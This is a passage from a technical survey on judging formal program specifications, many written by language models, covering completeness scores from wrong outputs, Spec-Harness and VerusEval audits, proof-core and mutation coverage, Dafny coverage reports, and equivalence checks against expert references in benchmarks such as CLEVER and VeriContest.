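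The complete postcondition scores highest, but the 4/5 for "the result is an element of the list" overstates how complete it is. As Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) point out in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, this postcondition accepts a program that returns the smallest element. It scores well here because four of the five wrong outputs are not in the list. For the input [50, 30, 70], the same method gives the wrong outputs 69, 71, 68, 72 and 0. None of these is in the list, so the incomplete postcondition scores 5/5, the same as the complete one.

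The most informative wrong outputs in the table are 5 and 8. The 5 is in the list but too small, and the 8 is large enough but not in the list, so each shows whether a particular clause is missing. The outputs 6 and 0 break both requirements, so either clause alone rejects them, and they mostly raise the scores of incomplete postconditions. Wrong outputs chosen by hand are therefore more useful if they break only one requirement.

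### Running the check or proving it

If the specification is ordinary code, such as a Python function, checking an input-output pair takes one function call. Contracts for verifiers are often harder to run. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) extended a feature of Verus that compiles specifications into normal Rust code, then tested model-written specifications for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. In one of their examples, a program must return the position of the leftmost 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from 0. The right answer is 1, but a postcondition that requires only a 20 at the returned position also accepts 3. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that gave the right verdict on every test case for 77.8% of the problems. Other frontier models did so for 51 to 58%.

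Some specifications can't run at all. A statement about all integers would take infinitely many evaluations, and ghost variables, which exist only for the proof, have no value when the program runs. For these cases, Lahiri proposed in 2024 to let the verifier decide. His tool replaces the body of the function with a stub that fixes the input and returns the chosen output. For the maximum, with one of the incomplete postconditions, the stub could look like this in Dafny:

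```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> m >= a[k]
{
  assume {:axiom} a == [5, 3, 7];
  m := 8;
}
```

If Dafny verifies the stub, the postcondition permits 8 for this input. The proof needs no loop invariants, because the stub has no loop.

Lahiri tried this on specifications that GPT-4 had written for small tasks and human reviewers had labelled. One task was to find the elements that two arrays share. The contract required every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbade repeats, and the reviewers labelled it strong. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result contains 4 and 5, but the contract also permitted just [4] or just [5], and it scored only 0.6. Changing one "if" to "if and only if" would repair it. Apart from a few exceptions like this one, contracts labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored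 below it.

An altered output can still be correct. In this task, [5, 4] is as good as [4, 5], so a tool that reorders lists to create wrong outputs would penalise a good contract. Lahiri's tool drops or inserts an element instead. He considered using the verifier to prove that the contract forces the expected output, but decided against it, partly because a contract that rightly permits both orders would fail.

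The weak point of Lahiri's method is that it counts a failed proof as a rejection, although the verifier may have missed a proof that exists. He argues this is rarely a problem, because he scores completeness only after the verifier has proved the contract for all the right outputs. The proof for a wrong output would differ only in one concrete value, so the verifier would probably find it if the contract permitted that output. This argument is plausible but remains a conjecture.

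His prototype could check only 64 of 153 specifications. It often failed to read the Dafny files correctly, which better engineering could fix, but some of the proofs were inherently hard. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier may have to check every smaller number as a possible divisor. Verifiers can be surprisingly bad at such concrete calculations, even though they are good at general arguments about loops.

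### Spec-Harness's four scores

Spec-Harness, by Misu and colleagues, applies the same idea to Java and also tests preconditions. It computes four scores, each with the same formula:

score = checks that count / checks that the verifier decided

Write i for an input, o for the output that the reference implementation returns for it, and o′ for an altered output. The scores differ in what they check and in what the verifier must prove for a check to count:

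| Score | Checked on | Counts if the verifier proves | A low score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostCorr | Right pairs (i, o) | Pre(i) ⇒ Post(i, o) | The postcondition rejects right outputs |
| PostComp | Wrong pairs (i, o′) | Pre(i) and not Post(i, o′) | The contract permits wrong outputs |
| PreCorr | Valid inputs i | Pre(i) | The precondition is too strong |
| PreComp | Invalid inputs i | not Pre(i) | The precondition is too weak |

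The condition for PostComp includes Pre(i) because a contract permits any output on an input that its precondition excludes. A wrong output therefore doesn't count as rejected merely because its input is excluded, and a precondition that is too strong lowers PostComp as well as PreCorr. For a function like `changeCase`, the four scores can show that the contract needs both a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition, which a single mutation score can't.

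Spec-Harness attempts two proofs for every check, one that the condition holds and one that its negation holds, to avoid guessing what a failed proof means. If neither succeeds within 300 seconds, the check is undecided, and Spec-Harness leaves it out of both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the verifier proves that a contract rejects three of five wrong outputs and permits one, but can't decide the last. PostComp is then 3/4, while Lahiri's rule would give 4/5. When a contract uses helper methods with contracts of their own, Spec-Harness also discards any check for which both proofs succeed, since that can happen only if the assumptions contradict each other.

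Leaving out undecided checks is fairer to the specification, but the score then covers only the cases that are easy enough for the verifier to decide. A user should look at both the score and the number of checks decided.

Spec-Harness generates candidate inputs and runs the reference implementation on them. If the program returns normally, the tool treats the input as valid and the output as right. If the program throws an exception or times out, the tool treats the input as invalid. It then picks five input-output pairs for each task, preferring ones that reach new branches or kill new mutants, and alters each output in up to five ways. For an integer, these are the five alterations in the table above. The selected pairs exercise the code well, covering about 98% of the branches in the benchmark programs and killing 89% of their mutants. However, any bugs in the reference implementation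 become part of the standard for right outputs, and Spec-Harness counts every altered output as wrong, even for tasks with several acceptable answers.

### An audit of 14,936 verified specifications

Misu and colleagues collected every specification that OpenJML had accepted in a large comparison of methods on 782 Java programs. The specifications came from Houdini, Daikon, and six language models using the prompts from SpecGen, AutoSpec and FormalBench. Of the 14,936 specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition and 5.6% came with altered code. More than half of those without a postcondition (1,888 of 3,395) were just the original program with no specification added.

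The researchers gave all of these zero on every score, and called a specification adequate if both PostCorr and PostComp were at least 0.75. Two specifications could not be scored. Of the rest, 65.2% reached the threshold for PostCorr, 40.1% for PostComp, and 35.6% for both. Nearly a fifth (18.9%) had a perfect PostCorr and a PostComp below 0.25, so they accepted every right output and most of the wrong ones.

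Missing postconditions and altered code explain much of the low total. Among specifications with neither problem, about 48% were adequate. "Adequate" is a weaker standard than "complete". For example, on the input [5, 3, 7], the postcondition "the result is an element of the list" has a PostComp of 0.8 and would count as adequate.

Verifier acceptance was most misleading for Houdini, which had the highest verification rates, 94% on one benchmark and 67% on the other, but produced adequate specifications for only 2% and 0% of the tasks. In 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. Houdini removes only the clauses that the verifier refutes, and the verifier never refutes a precondition because it treats preconditions as assumptions. Candidates such as `x > y` and `x < y` can therefore both stay, and together they exclude every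 input. The resulting contract trivially accepts all right outputs. It also excludes all invalid inputs, so its PreComp can look excellent, and only PreCorr and PostComp expose the problem.

Daikon's postconditions failed in a different way. A typical postcondition for the absolute value of a number requires that if the input is one of three values seen in earlier runs, the result is one of the three outputs seen then. It allows any result for other inputs.

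Most of the language models in the audit are old by now, but the gap between verified and adequate has not closed. In a separate test, the coding agent Codex, running gpt-6.1-sol, produced verified specifications for 74% of a sample of 120 FormalBench programs, and adequate ones for 25%. It had access to the verifier but not to the scores. (Misu and colleagues also tried giving agents the scores as feedback.)

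### How well the scores agree with people

To validate the scores, two doctoral students with seven years of Java experience each rated 100 verified specifications without knowing where they came from or how they had scored. After the students settled their disagreements, the researchers compared their ratings with the Spec-Harness scores. For the two precondition scores, agreement was 0.72 and 0.70 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. PostComp had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the students' ratings of completeness. The verdict "adequate" matched the students' overall judgement for 67 of the 100 specifications. This level of agreement makes the verdict useful for comparing methods, but not reliable enough to decide whether to accept a single specification.

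Most of the mismatches involved preconditions that reject valid inputs. The threshold may be partly responsible. If a precondition excludes one of the five tested inputs, PostComp can still be 0.8 and PostCorr can still be perfect, so the verdict doesn't change.

FormalBench's mutation-based completeness rate ranked specifications better than PostComp did. On the 55 of the 100 specifications that verified under FormalBench's settings, PostComp had a correlation of 0.45 with the students' completeness ratings, compared with 0.72 for FormalBench's rate. Yet only 27% of FormalBench's kills came from the postcondition, while 32% were timeouts and 40% were other failures in the changed code. Misu and colleagues do not explain why a rate based mostly on such failures ranks specifications so well. Perhaps models that write detailed contracts also write detailed invariants, which break easily when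 the code changes. The rate seems the better choice for ranking specifications, and PostComp for finding out what to repair.

The validation also showed that scores for some methods can be too low, because OpenJML's settings ignore overflow and rounding and the stubs cannot express a method that changes an array in place. Other scores are too high. Suppose a function returns 10, 20 or 30 depending on the input, and the postcondition requires only that the result be one of these three. Changing 20 by one or two, or replacing it with 0, never produces 10 or 30, so the postcondition rejects every altered output even though it would accept 10 or 30 where 20 is correct. Using the results for other inputs as additional wrong outputs would reveal this weakness. Spec-Harness also doesn't test what a method must leave unchanged or what must hold when it throws an exception.

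### Which defects test cases can expose

VerusEval, the October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, measures what such tests miss. It covers 13,716 Rust files, each with a contract, code and proof, that language models generated for 762 tasks. The test suites contain 11,641 cases, made up of correct input-output pairs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. They include a wrong output only if the task's reference contract rejects it. This avoids penalising a contract for permitting several right answers, provided that the reference permits them too.

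Verus accepted about half of the files. The researchers could evaluate the contract in 7,081 of these, and they checked whether it was vacuous, whether it passed the test cases, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to the reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. The test cases alone rejected 23.6%. Of the contracts that passed every available test case, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The others may still be correct, because a failed proof doesn't establish a difference, but passing the tests is weak evidence of equivalence.

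To see which differences the tests detect, Wang and colleagues took 395 contracts that were equivalent to their references and made small changes in a known direction. They kept a changed contract only if Verus still accepted the code:

| Change | Changed contracts | Cases that should expose it | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition made stronger | 394 | Right pairs | 391 |
| Precondition made weaker | 62 | Invalid inputs | 46 |
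| Postcondition made weaker | 415 | Wrong outputs | 334 |
| Postcondition made stronger | 72 | Right pairs | 0 |

The last row shows zero because the suites get their right outputs by running the reference code. That code satisfies the strengthened postcondition, so its outputs do too. Suppose the user accepts shared elements in any order, but the code happens to sort them and the contract requires sorted results. The contract is incorrect because it rejects right outputs. Testing can reveal this only with a right output that the code never produces, such as [5, 4], which a person or a second, independently written program has to supply.

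Many of the other misses occurred for the simpler reason that the remaining conditions still rejected every invalid input. In one task, the contract required a positive number N and an array of exactly N elements. After the researchers removed the first condition, the contract permitted N = 0, but the tests did not detect this because every invalid input also had the wrong array length. Wang and colleagues recommend that each invalid input violate a different condition and each wrong output a different guarantee, as 5 and 8 do in the maximum example.

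The suites can also inherit mistakes from the reference. One reference for the minimum of an array did not require the result to be in the array, so the suite could not include any output below the true minimum as a wrong output. All 11 accepted contracts for this task, from five models, included the missing requirement and failed the comparison because of it. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it.

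Higher acceptance did not reliably mean better contracts in this study either. With the same workflow, the share of tasks with a file that Verus accepted was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama 4 Maverick, but the two models' contracts did not clearly differ in how they compared with the references.

### When the prover is too weak

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, used language models to write proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant that relies on its users to supply them. Across the 164 HumanEval problems, a specification had to accept an average of about 756 right input-output pairs, each with a proof that Rocq had checked. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best prover, so the researchers used it to test the specifications written by all six models.

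Scores ranged from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.0% for Gemini's own specifications. But specifications that experts had written and reviewed passed only 30.5% of the time. Gemini could prove the first right pair for 124 of these expert specifications, and all the pairs for only 50. The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of proving at least as much as the difficulty of specifying. Some proofs failed for reasons unrelated to the specification's meaning, such as large numbers making the checker run out of memory for nested calls. Yang and colleagues also found that proofs became substantially harder when the experts' specifications could not use recursive functions that Rocq can compute. Using computable definitions where possible therefore makes a specification easier to test.

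The tests found real errors. One task is to return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiled, but it required every position where the result appears in the list to come no later than every position of a longest string. For the list ["a", "a"], position 1 would have to come no later than position 0. No output can satisfy that, so the specification rejects the right answer.

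The study provides much less evidence about completeness. Each problem had ten wrong outputs. Gemini first judged whether the specification permitted each one, and tried to prove that it did only if the judgement was yes. A specification failed only if a proof succeeded. Across all six models, no specification that had accepted all the right pairs failed this test. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications which pass all the positive tests are usually precise. But a specification could also pass because Gemini judged wrongly or failed to find a proof, since the method never proves that a specification rejects anything. The specifications that reached this stage may also be for unusually easy problems. Spec-Harness's paired proofs would distinguish a proven rejection from a failure to prove acceptance.

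### Finding test cases without a correct program

Most of these suites rely on a program that already works. A user who starts from a plain-language requirement must find right and wrong cases another way, and a few obvious ones are not enough. Agarwal and colleagues found that models' measured success fell steadily as the tests became more numerous and varied. Their suites included "hacks", inputs that contestants had written to break other people's solutions, which exposed faulty specifications that the official contest tests had missed. Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 models on 40 tasks and also found that automatically generated tests exposed wrong specifications that had passed the hand-written ones. Having a language model judge the specification is no substitute for testing, since the judge that Agarwal and colleagues tried missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught.

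A language model can write the cases, however. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked GPT-5 for examples that satisfy and examples that violate each of 43 requirements for small Alloy models. With a few worked examples in the prompt, 96% of the cases were valid. The researchers then ran the cases on thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted. On average, one example of each kind missed 38% of the wrong specifications for a requirement, while five of each missed 6%. These averages cover only the requirements for which every generated case was valid, between 34 and 41 of the 43.

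One requirement was "Only students can be enrolled in courses." A student might write the implication backwards, as "every student is enrolled in some course." An example in which a professor who isn't a student is enrolled reveals the mistake, because this specification wrongly permits it. The most common wrong answer, that no professor is enrolled, correctly rejects that example. A valid example in which someone who is both a professor and a student is enrolled would expose this error, as would an invalid example in which someone who is neither is enrolled. Anyone who assumes that each person is either a professor or a student, but not both, could easily overlook these two examples.

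GPT-5's errors came from similar assumptions. Across three runs, 14 cases contradicted the intended meaning, nine of them for "A professor cannot teach colleagues". Like many students, GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but the intended meaning was professors who teach a course together. It made this mistake in every run, so repeating the request would not have revealed it. If the same model also writes the specification, it may well make the same mistake there, and the specification will then pass its tests. A person should therefore read the generated cases for requirements with ambiguous words, since a concrete example of who teaches whom is much easier to judge than a formula.

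## Measuring which parts of the program the specification constrains

Specification coverage is the share of a program's parts that the specification constrains. The uncovered parts show where a requirement may be missing. A low completeness score shows that the specification permits wrong outputs, but it doesn't identify which lines of the program are unconstrained.

A line counts towards specification coverage only if the specification depends on what the line does, whereas test coverage includes any line that the tests run, even if nothing checks its results. A verifier also processes lines whose effects don't matter to the specification, so a program can have full test coverage and be fully verified while its specification constrains very little of it.

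The example below is a loop that finds the maximum of a non-empty list. It has six parts, namely four assignments and two conditions.

```
m := a[0];
i := 1;
while i < |a| {
  if a[i] > m {
    m := a[i];
  }
  i := i + 1;
}
```

### Mutation coverage and proof-core coverage

In mutation coverage, a part is covered if changing it breaks the property. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, define it for circuits. They flip a signal in one state, or fix it at 0 or 1 throughout, and check the property again. They leave input signals alone, because the circuit doesn't control them. With one change per part, the score is:

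mutation coverage = parts whose change breaks the property / all parts

This takes a new verification run for every change. *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification* (2017) proposes a cheaper measure that examines the proof of the unchanged program. Ghassabani (2018), in *Inductive Validity Cores*, sets out the definition in detail. Treat the program as a set T of facts, one for each part, such as "after this line, `m` equals `a[i]`". A minimal core S is a subset of T that is enough to prove the property P, but is no longer enough if we remove any one of its facts:

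S ⊢ P, and S \ {t} ⊬ P for every t in S

proof-core coverage = |S| / |T|

If we remove the fact about the assignment `m := a[i]`, `m` could have any value afterward, so we can no longer prove that it is an element of the list. Skipping the line has a different effect, because the loop then returns `a[0]`, which is still an element.

For the postcondition "the result is an element of the list", the core contains every part except the comparison `a[i] > m`, so coverage is 5/6. The proof depends on `m` starting as an element and being assigned only elements, and on `i` staying in range. It doesn't depend on the comparison, so the postcondition would still hold if we replaced `>` with `<`, which would make the program return the minimum.

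For the specification "the result is at least every element", the core contains all six parts. But the proof relies only on the fact that, after `m := a[i]`, `m` is no smaller than `a[i]` or any earlier element. This is also true after the mutant `m := a[i] + 1`, so the mutant survives.

| Postcondition | Part | Does the proof use it? | Change | Does the change break the postcondition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
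| The result is an element | `a[i] > m` | no | `a[i] < m` | no |
| The result is an element | `m := a[i]` | yes | `m := a[i] + 1` | yes |
| The result is at least every element | `a[i] > m` | yes | `a[i] < m` | yes |
| The result is at least every element | `m := a[i]` | yes | `m := a[i] + 1` | no |

The two definitions disagree in the last row only because of the mutant we chose. If the mutant were `m := a[i] - 1`, the program would return 4 for [3, 5], which breaks the postcondition, so both definitions would count the assignment as covered. Mutation coverage therefore depends on which mutants someone tries. Proof-core coverage doesn't use mutants, but it shows only that the proof needs some fact about a line, not that the specification determines the line's exact effect.

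### When a property has several minimal proofs

A property can have more than one minimal core, so proof-core coverage can depend on which one the tool finds. *Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores* (Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek) gives the example of an aircraft switch that turns on a device at low altitude. The switch has two altimeters and turns the device on if either reads below a threshold. The property requires only that the device be on when both read below it. Either altimeter is enough to prove this, so there are two minimal cores. Each contains four of the model's eight equations, and they share three.

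| What counts as covered | Score |
|---|---|
| Equations in one minimal core | 4/8 |
| Equations in every minimal core | 3/8 |
| Equations in at least one minimal core | 5/8 |

A report based on a single core will show one altimeter's equation as covered and the other's as uncovered, although both play the same role in the property. The last measure is best suited to finding code that the specification does not constrain, because an equation outside all the minimal cores is not used in any of these proofs.

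Ghassabani proves that the strictest measure, which requires a part to be in every minimal core, is equal to mutation coverage when each mutation removes a part's fact altogether. If the property can't be proved without a fact t, then every set of facts that proves it must contain t. If every minimal core contains t, then the facts left after removing t include no minimal core and can't prove the property. In the switch example, the property can be proved without either altimeter's equation as long as the other remains, so neither counts as covered, even though the three equations that do count are not enough to prove the property.

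In Ghassabani's tests on 660 models, average coverage differed little between measures, at 42% for parts in every core, 45% for a single minimal core and 48% for parts in any core. The time needed varied far more. Finding an approximately minimal core added 31% to the proof time on average, while making sure that it was minimal added 2,276%. The approximate cores were only about 8% larger, so they are a reasonable choice for routine use, although they slightly overstate coverage.

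### From uncovered code to missing requirements

Ghassabani also shows how coverage can guide the repair of a specification, using a slightly different version of the altitude switch. The initial requirements covered only three equations because they referred to values that the program itself computes, such as whether an altimeter is below the threshold. They would have held even if the program had used the wrong threshold. Rewriting them in terms of the measured altitude fixed this. Checking the equations that were still uncovered then revealed an "and" that should have been an "or" in the rule for turning the device off. It also showed that no requirement covered altitudes just above the threshold, where the device should stay as it was.

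In real projects, a gap in the specification may be intentional, since specifications often leave details to the programmer. Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, use the project's tests to help tell intentional gaps from mistakes. Their tool, FAST, mutates the code, then verifies each mutant and runs the tests on it. If a mutant passes verification but fails a test, the tests contain a requirement that the specification lacks. If it passes both and the tests exercise the changed code, FAST treats the gap as intentional. If it passes both but the tests don't exercise that code, a person has to decide whether the gap is intentional.

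Ji and Xu tried this on the core code of the Diem Payment Network, written in Move, a language for blockchain programs. FAST found 404 places to mutate, few enough to try a random change at each one without a guided search. Sixteen mutants survived verification, and 13 of them exposed gaps in the specification, which the project then fixed. Tests caught four of the 13, and four more after the project extended its test setup. Of the three survivors that exposed no gap, one was equivalent to the original program. The other two changed one factor of a transaction fee while the other factor was zero, which left the product unchanged, and the specification deliberately constrained only the product.

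One serious gap involved the account's sequence number, which the code must increase by 1 after each transaction so that an attacker can't submit an old transaction again. A mutant that added 0 passed verification. Mutation coverage was still about 96%, since only 16 of the 404 places had a surviving mutant. The list of surviving mutants is more useful than the score, because a specification can have high coverage and still allow a security flaw.

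Ji and Xu used a guided search for s2n, Amazon's implementation of the TLS protocol for encrypted connections. The s2n code has 6,772 places to mutate, and one verification run takes tens of minutes. The search is based on fuzz testing, which evolves random inputs to find bugs. FAST keeps the mutants that remove some verification errors or cause new ones, and mutates them further. In 72 hours it found 348 survivors. Ji and Xu inspected 22, favouring those that failed tests, and concluded that 21 exposed gaps. The proportion among all 348 is therefore probably lower. The guided search contributed little here, since 327 of the survivors needed only one change.

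### Coverage reports in current verifiers

Ji and Xu knew of no tool that reported how much of a program's code a specification covers. Dafny's developers announced such a feature in October 2023, and *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes how it works. Dafny labels each statement and each clause of the specification. It then gives the solver the facts about the program and the negation of the claim to be proved. If these contradict each other, the proof succeeds, and the solver returns the labels it used to derive the contradiction. Parts whose labels are not returned are uncovered.

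An uncovered assignment means that the specification doesn't constrain it or that the program never reaches it. An uncovered precondition means that the proof didn't use it, and an uncovered postcondition means that it holds vacuously.

Dafny's example for the report is a binary search that has no postcondition. Dafny still checks that every array access is in range, so the code that computes the search position counts as covered. The lines `return mid` and `return -1` appear under "Unused by proof", because the program could return any number and still verify. The option `--verification-coverage-report` produces a coloured version of the source code.

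Tomb and Joshi measured the overhead on four code bases. The median time per proof hardly changed, but the mean rose by 20 to 73% because a few hard proofs became much slower. In one project, the number of failed proofs rose from 3 to 15. They also counted 707 warnings about unnecessary or contradictory assumptions. They did not count unconstrained code, so the study does not show how often the reports reveal an incomplete specification.

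The solver's core may not be minimal, so Dafny can show a line as covered although the proof doesn't need it. Dafny also tracks the body of a function only as a whole. (In Dafny, functions are pure definitions, whereas code with loops and assignments goes in methods.)

Other verifiers use the word "coverage" for different things:

- JasperGold, a commercial verifier for circuits, reports proof-core coverage, but also cone-of-influence coverage. As *LASA* (2025) explains, the latter concerns the logic that influences an assertion. In the loop above, the comparison influences `m`, so it is in the cone of influence even for "the result is an element", where the proof doesn't use it.
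- Kani's *Coverage*, part of the documentation of a verifier for Rust, describes a line-by-line report that helps users notice when their assumptions exclude inputs they meant to check. This is closer to test coverage.
- Certora's *Coverage Info* describes a report on which values matter to a proof. Its basic mode is fast but can mark relevant values as irrelevant and vice versa, so surprising results are worth repeating in the advanced mode.

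### Coverage of specifications written by language models

Few studies have applied coverage to specifications written by language models. The most direct test is *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026), which presents a tool built on Dafny's reports. The tool distinguishes code that helps to prove a postcondition from code that only supports other checks, such as whether an array index is in range. Without this distinction, much of a program can appear covered just because it keeps the indices valid. The tool can also minimise the solver's cores by removing one element at a time.

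The researchers ran it on 252 small Dafny programs written by GPT-4 and PaLM-2, and compared the results with labels that people had assigned in an earlier study. ProofPulse called a program's postconditions strong if the proof used all of them and every line of the body helped to prove them. With minimised cores, the results were:

| Human label | Programs | Flagged as weak by ProofPulse |
|---|---|---|
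| Strong postcondition | 184 | 0 |
| Weak postcondition | 34 | 13 |

ProofPulse's flags were therefore reliable, but it missed 21 of the 34 weak postconditions. The paper reports a precision of 90% for ProofPulse's "strong" verdicts, only six percentage points above the 84% that calling every postcondition strong would have achieved.

ProofPulse flagged 104 preconditions as unnecessary, and the human reviewers agreed on 98. Some of the other six may be tool errors, because ProofPulse always reports conditions with `forall` as uncovered, even when the proof needs them. A precondition can also matter to the user even if the proof doesn't need it. For example, a function that computes a cylinder's volume may require a non-negative radius. The proof of its postcondition doesn't use this requirement, because the square of a negative number is positive, but a cylinder can't have a negative radius.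 Removing every precondition that the proof doesn't use can therefore make the specification allow invalid inputs.

Coverage can also guide the generation of hardware assertions. *MicroAssert* (2026) describes a system for processor designs that generates assertions, proves them in JasperGold and finds which statements in the design the proofs did not use. It then generates more assertions for those statements and repeats the process until coverage stops rising. This can find parts of a design that the earlier assertions missed, but higher coverage doesn't show that the new assertions express what the designer wanted.

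### Why full coverage does not establish completeness

For the loop above, the postcondition "the result is at least every element" has a proof-core coverage of 6/6, the same as the complete postcondition, although it permits results that aren't in the list. Coverage can't distinguish the two postconditions because a proof may use a line without depending on its exact effect.

Coverage also depends on the size of the parts being measured. After Ghassabani repaired the requirements for the altitude switch, they covered every equation. But the requirement for altitudes just above the threshold did so on its own, although it doesn't determine when the device should turn on or off. Its proof used some part of each equation, and the tool counted the whole equation as covered. Splitting the equations into smaller pieces exposes this gap, but it also slows the analysis, and on some models the strictest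 measure took tens of hours. Splitting would not help with the loop, because `m := a[i]` is already a single step and the proof still needs it.

Full coverage is not always the right target. Chockler and colleagues note that low coverage can mean the system contains redundant parts. A complete specification may also leave code uncovered if that code only writes a log or makes the program faster.

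Finally, coverage only measures code that exists. Suppose a bank wants to limit how much a customer can withdraw each day, but the programmer forgot the limit and a language model wrote the specification from the code. The specification may then cover every line even though the limit is missing.

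## Comparing with specifications written by experts

An expert's specification can serve as the reference only if it is correct and we have a way to compare other specifications with it.

Comparing the text of a generated specification with an expert's doesn't work well, because specifications that mean the same thing can look quite different. In Dafny, for example, `m in a` and `exists k :: 0 <= k < |a| && a[k] == m` both require `m` to be an element of the list `a`. Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues met this problem with test assertions, each of which checks the result of a single test. For *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, they removed 13,866 developer-written assertions from 135 Java projects and asked ten open-weight models to write replacements. Even for the two best models, the text of the replacement contained the original, or the original contained the replacement, for only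 about 29% of the assertions. The researchers regard this as an underestimate of how many replacements were right. PostcondBench also has references refined by experts, but it evaluates postconditions with tests and mutants instead of comparing text.

### Proving implication in both directions

A prover can compare what two specifications mean. Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition of the reference, and P′ and Q′ those of the generated specification. The two are equivalent if all four of these implications hold, the last two for every input x that satisfies P:

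| Implication | What a counterexample shows, if the reference is right |
|---|---|
| P(x) ⇒ P′(x) | The generated precondition is too strong: it excludes a valid input |
| P′(x) ⇒ P(x) | The generated precondition is too weak: it admits an invalid input |
| Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y) | The generated postcondition is incorrect: it rejects a right output |
| Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) | The generated postcondition is incomplete: it accepts a wrong output |

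Suppose the reference postcondition Q for the maximum of a list requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every element, while the generated postcondition Q′ requires only the second condition. Then Q implies Q′, so Q′ is correct, but Q′ does not imply Q, so Q′ is incomplete. For [3, 1, 4], for example, Q′ accepts 100. If Q′ also required the result to be even, neither postcondition would imply the other. Q′ would still accept 100 for [3, 1, 4], and it would reject 5, the correct maximum, for [3, 1, 5].

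A failed proof doesn't show that an implication is false, so the next step is to look for a counterexample, either by trying altered outputs or, as Spec-Harness does, by running the prover on the opposite claim. A counterexample helps even users who don't fully trust the reference, because it turns the disagreement into a question they can answer, such as "Is 100 an acceptable maximum of [3, 1, 4]?" If neither a proof nor a counterexample is found, the comparison is undecided and shouldn't count as a failure.

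### CLEVER and VERINA

*CLEVER* (2025) presents a benchmark of 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems, adapted to Lean. The model reads a description, writes a specification without seeing the reference specification, and must then prove that the two specifications are equivalent. After that, it writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference. In the original tests, each limited to ten minutes, the best method passed the specification stage for only 3 of the 161 problems.

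VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean problems by Ye and colleagues, combines proof with testing. A language model first tries to prove how the generated specification relates to the reference. It rarely succeeds, so most of the scoring relies on test suites and randomly generated cases. Testing gives a result in many cases where CLEVER's method would record only a failed proof, but it can miss a difference on an untested input. Ye and colleagues object that CLEVER's method depends on a correct and complete reference, which real-world users may not have.

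CLEVER often lacked a sound reference specification too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three coding agents on the benchmark, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove its specification equivalent to the reference was allowed to argue that the reference was wrong, that its own specification was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the description. The researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 references were faulty, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. Another problem had a faulty helper function, which left 80 problems with a sound reference.

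The table shows how many problems Claude solved in at least one of up to three runs:

| | All 161 problems | The 80 with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 67 (42%) | 65 (81%) |
| Specification judged a valid reading of the description | 159 (99%) | 78 (98%) |

The 99% is less certain than the 42% because it depends on the agent's own judgement, although the researchers inspected that judgement. Still, most of the gap clearly comes from the references, not from Claude.

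For 13 of the problems with a sound reference, Claude wrote valid specifications but none that matched the reference, because the description allowed more than one reading. For example, one description requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but leaves open whether a single-digit month is acceptable. Of the 142 differences that the researchers classified, 73 concerned inputs at or beyond the edge of the intended range, such as an empty list or a negative number.

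Better prompts did little to close this gap. Adding guidelines, examples and test cases raised the number of valid specifications in Claude's runs from 147 to 157, but the number that matched the reference fell from 59 to 56. The researchers then asked Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 problems still unmatched. It wrote 290 specifications, and 15 of them matched, covering 11 problems. Scoring specifications this way therefore requires problem descriptions precise enough to settle in advance which reading is intended.

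Whether a specification was stronger or weaker than the reference also depended on the model. In the first run, Claude's specification was stronger in 15 of 22 such disagreements and weaker in 1, while GPT-5.4's was stronger in 4 and weaker in 12. A user could therefore get a stricter or looser contract from the same description by changing models.

An equivalence proof can also succeed for a bad reason. If Gen(f, x) means that program f satisfies the generated specification on input x, and Ref(f, x) means the same for the reference, CLEVER asks for a proof of:

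∀f. (∀x. Gen(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Ref(f, x))

A generated specification can be equivalent to the reference merely because no program satisfies either one. For example, if no program can satisfy the generated specification on input 0, and none can satisfy the reference on input 5, then both sides of the equivalence are false for every program. The equivalence therefore holds even if the specifications disagree on every other input. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences. Comparing the specifications separately on each input would prevent this, as would requiring a program that provably satisfies each of them.

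### VeriContest

Xie and colleagues compare preconditions using proofs and postconditions using tests. Their benchmark, VeriContest, has 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, 722 from LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces. Each has a description, a reference specification, a program that the contest site accepted, and a proof that the program satisfies the specification. Experts wrote the first 91 by hand. A coding agent drafted the others, and at least two experts reviewed each.

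To score a generated precondition, GPT-5.5 writes proofs that it implies the expert's precondition and that the expert's precondition implies it, and Verus checks both proofs. GPT-5.5 can repair a failed proof up to five times. If the proof still fails, human experts compare the two preconditions. This is practical because most preconditions are simple limits on sizes and values.

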